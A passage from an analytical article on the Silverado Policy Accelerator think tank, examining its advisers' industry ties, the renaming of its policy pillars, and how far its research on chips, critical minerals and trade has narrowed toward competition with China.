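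The council can reasonably include people from industry, because a think tank that writes about mineral supply chains needs to know what a mine costs and why a refinery fails, and the people who know usually work in the industry. The companies' interests also conflict, so no single company could easily steer the council. For example, a tariff on Chinese rare-earth magnets would help American producers but could raise costs for General Motors, which has a lawyer on the council. But most of these businesses would welcome federal subsidies for domestic production, so their differences are less of a check on industry influence over that question.

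Silverado is open about these jobs. It prints advisers' employers beside their names, and in an earlier notice it also listed Kristi Rogers's seats on the boards of two cybersecurity companies. Nothing in the public record shows that an adviser's employer has given Silverado money or that an adviser has changed one of its recommendations. It would take correspondence, successive drafts of a report or a former employee's account to establish either claim or rule it out.

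Silverado has a written conflict-of-interest policy. Each year the charity sends the people it covers a list of its main vendors and the organizations it has done business with, and they must declare any interest. Directors with no interest in a transaction then vote on it. This procedure would cover a contract with a director's company but, as described in the 2024 return, not a report that recommended subsidies for an adviser's employer, because such a report involves no transaction.

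Readers know less about Silverado's donors than about its advisers. They can see that two rare-earth companies have staff on its council and discount its papers on rare earths accordingly, but they cannot adjust for the interests of whoever provided the $5.4 million in 2023 and 2024.

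## Has Silverado narrowed its focus to competition with China?

Silverado's publications have narrowed to supply chains rather than to competition with China. China is their most frequent subject but far from the only one. Silverado has not dropped any policy areas, and its official description of itself does not name China.

### From three pillars to four

The founders kept the three launch pillars in their anniversary letter of February 2022. A year later, the staff listed four "primary areas of focus" in Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Celebrating Silverado's Second Anniversary* (2023), adding "great power competition". But the standard description of Silverado in Silverado Policy Accelerator's *China Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Import Analysis* (2024), published that March, still listed three areas, including Eco²Sec.

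Silverado Policy Accelerator had "four areas of focus" by 17 October 2025, when it announced new advisers, so it made the change at some point in the preceding nineteen months. A version of its ideas page that seems to date from 2025 still includes Eco²Sec, which would put the renaming in that year unless the page was out of date.

Silverado had probably also added "AI" to a pillar's title by October 2025, because the announcement of the new advisers ends with the four current pillars. But Silverado may have added newer text to old announcements. Its press release about the May 2024 summit also ends with those four pillars, although the report from only two months earlier listed three, and it files posts from 2021 under the new names. The new names are certain only from the spring of 2026, when Silverado used all four in the invitation to its next summit, *The 4th Annual Silverado Summit*.

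The pillars changed less than their names did. Silverado renamed "Cybersecurity" to "Cybersecurity and AI" but kept the one-sentence description word for word, which does not mention AI. It renamed Eco²Sec to "Energy and Resource Security" and rewrote the description, keeping the opening words. Only National Security is new, though Alperovitch had been publishing on Russia since Silverado's first summer.

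### What Silverado says about itself

In 2021 Alperovitch told The Record that Silverado's goal was to promote "American and broader Western competitiveness and prosperity" in a new era of great power competition, which he explained as "the rise of China". Sometime before its current website went up, Silverado described the century's defining challenge as American leadership "amid renewed great-power competition". By late 2026 it had changed this to "renewed global competition", and the page refers only to "strategic and economic rivals".

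So the official language became vaguer about China. That is weak evidence of a change of mind, because a founder talks more freely in an interview than an organization does on its website, and the mission statement at the launch did not name China either. Silverado is also much blunter in its policy papers. *American Mandate* (2026), Silverado's June statement of its agenda, describes China as the main threat, with "predatory ambitions" in chips and a record of damaging steel, aluminum and solar manufacturing in other countries.

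Silverado's wording changed more on other subjects. The pillar that replaced Eco²Sec is meant to meet "21st-century resiliency goals" instead of "the 21st-century climate imperative". Silverado also dropped the trade pillar's aim to "advance equitable trade practices" but kept those about American workers and supply chains. In 2024, its standard description called on "the United States and its allies" to chart a course toward prosperity, but the same sentence in the 2026 summit invitation mentions only the United States. Allies still appear elsewhere on its website. Overall, the wording shifted toward American industry and away from climate and fairness, which would make sense if Silverado wanted the second Trump administration to listen to it.

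### What it publishes

Silverado Policy Accelerator's website feed lists 143 posts from March 2021 to the end of April 2026, including reports, op-eds, event summaries and data dashboards. The table shows how many mention China in their title or one-line summary, and how many mention Russia, Ukraine or Vladimir Putin there. A few posts mention both and are included in both counts.

| Year | Posts | China | Russia, Ukraine or Putin |
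|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (from March) | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| 2022 | 22 | 1 | 8 |
| 2023 | 19 | 5 | 1 |
| 2024 | 27 | 5 | 5 |
| 2025 | 52 | 11 | 0 |
| 2026 (to April) | 11 | 5 | 0 |

About a fifth of the entries in Silverado Policy Accelerator's catalogue from 2024 and 2025 mention China in their titles. The share rose to nearly half in early 2026 and was five of nine for the newest entries, which run from June to November 2026. This measure is crude because it gives an infographic the same weight as a long report and misses papers that are about China without saying so in the title, such as Silverado's 2025 comments to USTR on Chinese chip policy. Four of the five posts from early 2026 are also data trackers, which Silverado can update more quickly than it can write a report. Even so, the 2026 figures are the best evidence that Silverado has narrowed its focus.

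Cybersecurity declined more sharply than any other topic. It was the subject of half of the 26 posts through April 2022. Only seven of the 117 posts since then are labeled "Cybersecurity and AI", and they cover servers, chips, the AI race and a summit. None of the seven is mainly about hacking. The decline is surprising because Alperovitch called the organization "CrowdStrike 2.0".

The likely explanation is a change in who was writing. Many of the early posts were Alperovitch's opinion pieces for newspapers and magazines. In May 2022 Silverado hired Andrew David to lead its research, and he and his colleagues produced trade data and supply-chain reports. Silverado continued its cyber work in meetings. In February 2026 it held its third annual lunch for officials and companies before the Munich Cyber Security Conference. The guests discussed transatlantic cooperation against malicious hackers,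 according to Silverado's *Silverado Hosts 3rd Annual Tech Policy Lunch*.

### The 2022 priorities

Competition with China was one of several items in the plans that Silverado Policy Accelerator set out in February 2022 for the coming year. The organization wanted to make the United States more competitive in chips, design a "Net-Zero Trade Policy to drive climate outcomes", promote a circular economy (one that reuses and recycles materials), and carry out its cyber proposals. It also planned to offer advice on Russia and Ukraine and on competition between the United States and China.

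Silverado's work on chips grew into its longest-running research program. In June 2023, Hinman and Adina Renee Adler published a white paper on the circular economy. It covered trade rules for "reverse supply chains", which carry used goods back for repair or recycling. No later title in the feed, up to April 2026, mentions the subject.

The net-zero work lasted longer, under changing names. In August 2023 Silverado published *Net Zero Trade Policies for U.S. National Security*, a paper Hinman wrote for an Aspen Institute conference in Oslo. That December the staff followed it with technical notes on designing a border carbon measure, a charge on imports based on the emissions released in making them. By February 2025 they called it a "border pollution measure". They published a study of its likely effects on steel and aluminum the same day Silverado held a meeting at the Capitol with Senators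 Bill Cassidy, a Republican, and Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat. In July 2025 they grouped all of this together as work to "counter foreign polluters".

The new vocabulary probably made the idea easier for Republicans to support. But Silverado was already using "carbon" and "pollution" side by side in December 2023, more than a year before Trump returned to office, so the election does not fully explain the change. Silverado also gave up its climate work more slowly than its dropping the word "climate" might suggest.

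### Chips

Silverado made its main argument about chips in *Foundational Fabs*, published in October 2023. Foundational chips are made with older processes and have features of 28 nanometers or larger. They go into cars, medical devices and missiles, and account for about three-quarters of capacity at the world's foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. US export controls target the most advanced chips and largely do not cover foundational ones.

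David, Sarah Stewart and three colleagues gathered industry data on each stage of production in China, from design to packaging. They counted more than $50 billion of state investment in chip companies through the first two phases of a national fund, and found that the number of Chinese chip design firms rose from 736 in 2015 to 3,243 in 2022. They also found that Chinese firms could charge over 30 percent less than competitors elsewhere for some products, which they attributed to subsidies and other government help. According to Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Webinar Recap*, they recommended further trade measures, a published annual analysis of the industry, and more detailed categories in trade statistics.

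The price gap is evidence of pressure on other producers, but by itself it does not show how much of the discount comes from subsidies and how much from other factors, such as cheaper construction or labor. The request for better statistics was therefore sensible.

Sarah Stewart compared chips to steel in *Dominance by Design* (2025), her June testimony to the commission that advises Congress on economic and security relations with China. She argued that when demand falls, private companies cut production, while state-backed Chinese companies keep producing and take the private companies' customers. China now makes around half of the world's steel and aluminum. Borrowing an analogy from Alperovitch, she likened US policy to denying China carbon fiber while letting it corner the market in aluminum. In *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission 2025 Report* (2025), Silverado Policy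 Accelerator recalled that it had wanted tariffs on components, meaning the Chinese chips inside an imported product.

By Stewart's own figures, the danger looks less advanced than in steel. SEMI, an industry association, forecast that China would have 30 percent of the world's chipmaking capacity at the end of 2025, compared with 9 percent for the Americas and 47 percent for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan combined. China could still hurt buyers of chips that few others make, and its share of older chips is higher than its share of all chips. Stewart was also concerned about where the trend would lead, since Chinese firms planned to add much more capacity.

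Since March 2024 Silverado has tracked that expansion using customs data on China's imports of chipmaking machines. In its first study of these imports, Silverado reported that lithography equipment, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon, was the biggest cause of import growth in 2023. Total imports reached a record $51.1 billion in 2025, almost five times the level of a decade earlier. The record is a sign that China's chipmakers are expanding but still depend on foreign machines. Some companies may be stockpiling because they expect tighter export controls, so the total is an uncertain guide to future production.

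In 2026 Silverado's research moved further up the supply chain, to the materials that chips are made from. In June its report *China's Underestimated Semiconductor Silicon Wafer Industry* (2026) warned that Chinese wafer exports would probably keep growing and that American makers of the purified silicon used in wafers would lose sales. A report on silicon carbide wafers followed in October.

### Minerals and AI

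By 2025, critical minerals were Silverado's largest subject, and its proposals on them mostly concerned countries other than China. In January 2025 it published the *Mineral Security Trade Policy Framework*, a plan for the incoming Trump administration to negotiate mineral agreements quickly with trusted partners, using USTR's existing authority and cooperation between the president and Congress. Silverado's stated purpose was to start breaking "China's tightening grip on global supply chains". In November it published a similar plan for North America, and in March 2026 it sent USTR its views on a mineral agreement among several countries. The January framework is closer to the original accelerator idea than most of Silverado's research, because it specifies what a particular official should do and under what authority.

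Silverado's AI work has been mainly about hardware. In June 2025 it published a study of where American companies get their data center servers. That December it compared the United States and China in computing power, energy and essential components. China was more central in April 2026, when Alperovitch testified to the House Select Committee on China at a hearing titled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". According to Silverado's *Silverado Co-Founder Dmitri Alperovitch Testifies Before U.S. House Select Committee*, he and the other two witnesses broadly agreed that Chinese access to American technology, both legal and illegal, posed grave risks.

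### *World on the Brink* and the Summit

People who think of Silverado as an organization about China most often do so because of Alperovitch's book *World on the Brink*, whose subtitle begins "How America Can Beat China". He published it in April 2024 with the journalist Garrett Graff. They argue that the United States and China are already in a second Cold War, and that this is most likely to become a shooting war over Taiwan. Their strategy is to deter an invasion of Taiwan, keep the American lead in technologies such as advanced chips, and make the United States less dependent on China while keeping China dependent on the West.

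Silverado has treated the book almost as its own. It lists the book among its reports in its *Semiconductor and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Portfolio*, and Stewart cited it in her testimony, so it is fair to read the book as close to Silverado's position on China. But a single book on one subject is poor evidence of how much of Silverado's work concerns China. The proportion of posts mentioning China was lower in 2024, the year the book came out, than in 2023.

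The 2024 Silverado Summit, the annual event in wine country that Alperovitch had promised in 2021, also took its theme from the book. It took place that May in Rutherford, Napa Valley, under the title "World on the Brink: Accelerating a Path Towards Peace, Prosperity, and Global Competitiveness". The program also covered cybersecurity threats and using trade policy to promote clean energy.

Later summits focused on American industry. The April 2025 summit, again in Rutherford, was called "American Mandate: Build, Protect, Promote". Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Silverado's Third Annual Summit, American Mandate* describes a "trade masterclass" that Stewart led there with lawyers and negotiators. Hinman's keynote was about supply chains for chips, minerals and future industries such as fusion energy, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Maureen Hinman Delivers Silverado Summit 2025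 Keynote Presentation*. In 2026 Silverado moved the event to Leesburg, Virginia, much closer to the officials it wanted to reach, and called it "250+: Securing the Next American Era". The invitation lists AI, cybersecurity, energy, supply chains and manufacturing, and does not mention China. Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative and a former Silverado adviser, defended President Trump's tariffs as a way to serve domestic goals in a conversation with Stewart there, according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer at the Silverado Policy Accelerator Summit* (2026).

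### Russia, and trade with everyone else

For most of 2022, Silverado was better known for its work on Russia than on China. Alperovitch held public discussions of the war in Ukraine with military analysts such as Michael Kofman and Rob Lee, and he hosts Silverado's podcast, *Geopolitics Decanted*, which has covered the war at length. The podcast shows that Alperovitch's interests are wider than China but, like the book, it shows much less about what the staff research.

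The staff did study Russia for a time. In January 2023 they reported on how Russia was replacing goods it could no longer buy from the West. In 2024 they tracked its imports of machine tools, industrial robots and chips, using supplier countries' export records. But a main finding of the 2023 report was that China had become a replacement supplier, and one of the 2024 dashboards was entirely about Chinese exports to Russia. Silverado posted the last of this work in July 2024. The war continued, so the research ended for some other reason, perhaps because the trade analysts had more work on minerals and tariffs.

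The trade work is harder to classify. In 2024 Silverado studied platinum, niobium, tantalum and vanadium in the African countries that can export to the United States duty-free under the African Growth and Opportunity Act. It also held a roundtable on minerals with India. These projects are about Africa and India, but American officials want minerals from there largely because China controls so much of the supply. If every attempt to buy less from China counts as work on China, then almost all of Silverado's work does.

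A fairer test is whether Silverado would have had reason to do the work if China were not a rival. Much of its minerals research would probably fail that test. But Silverado has also tracked American car imports since the 2025 tariffs, mapped steel and aluminum jobs by state, and advised USTR on the 2026 review of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement, whose environment chapter Stewart had negotiated. In October 2026 it published *Electrifying U.S. Exports*, which lists steps Congress and the administration could take to help American companies sell electrical equipment and electricity services abroad. Hinman had promoted environmental technology exports at the Commerce Department years before Silverado existed.
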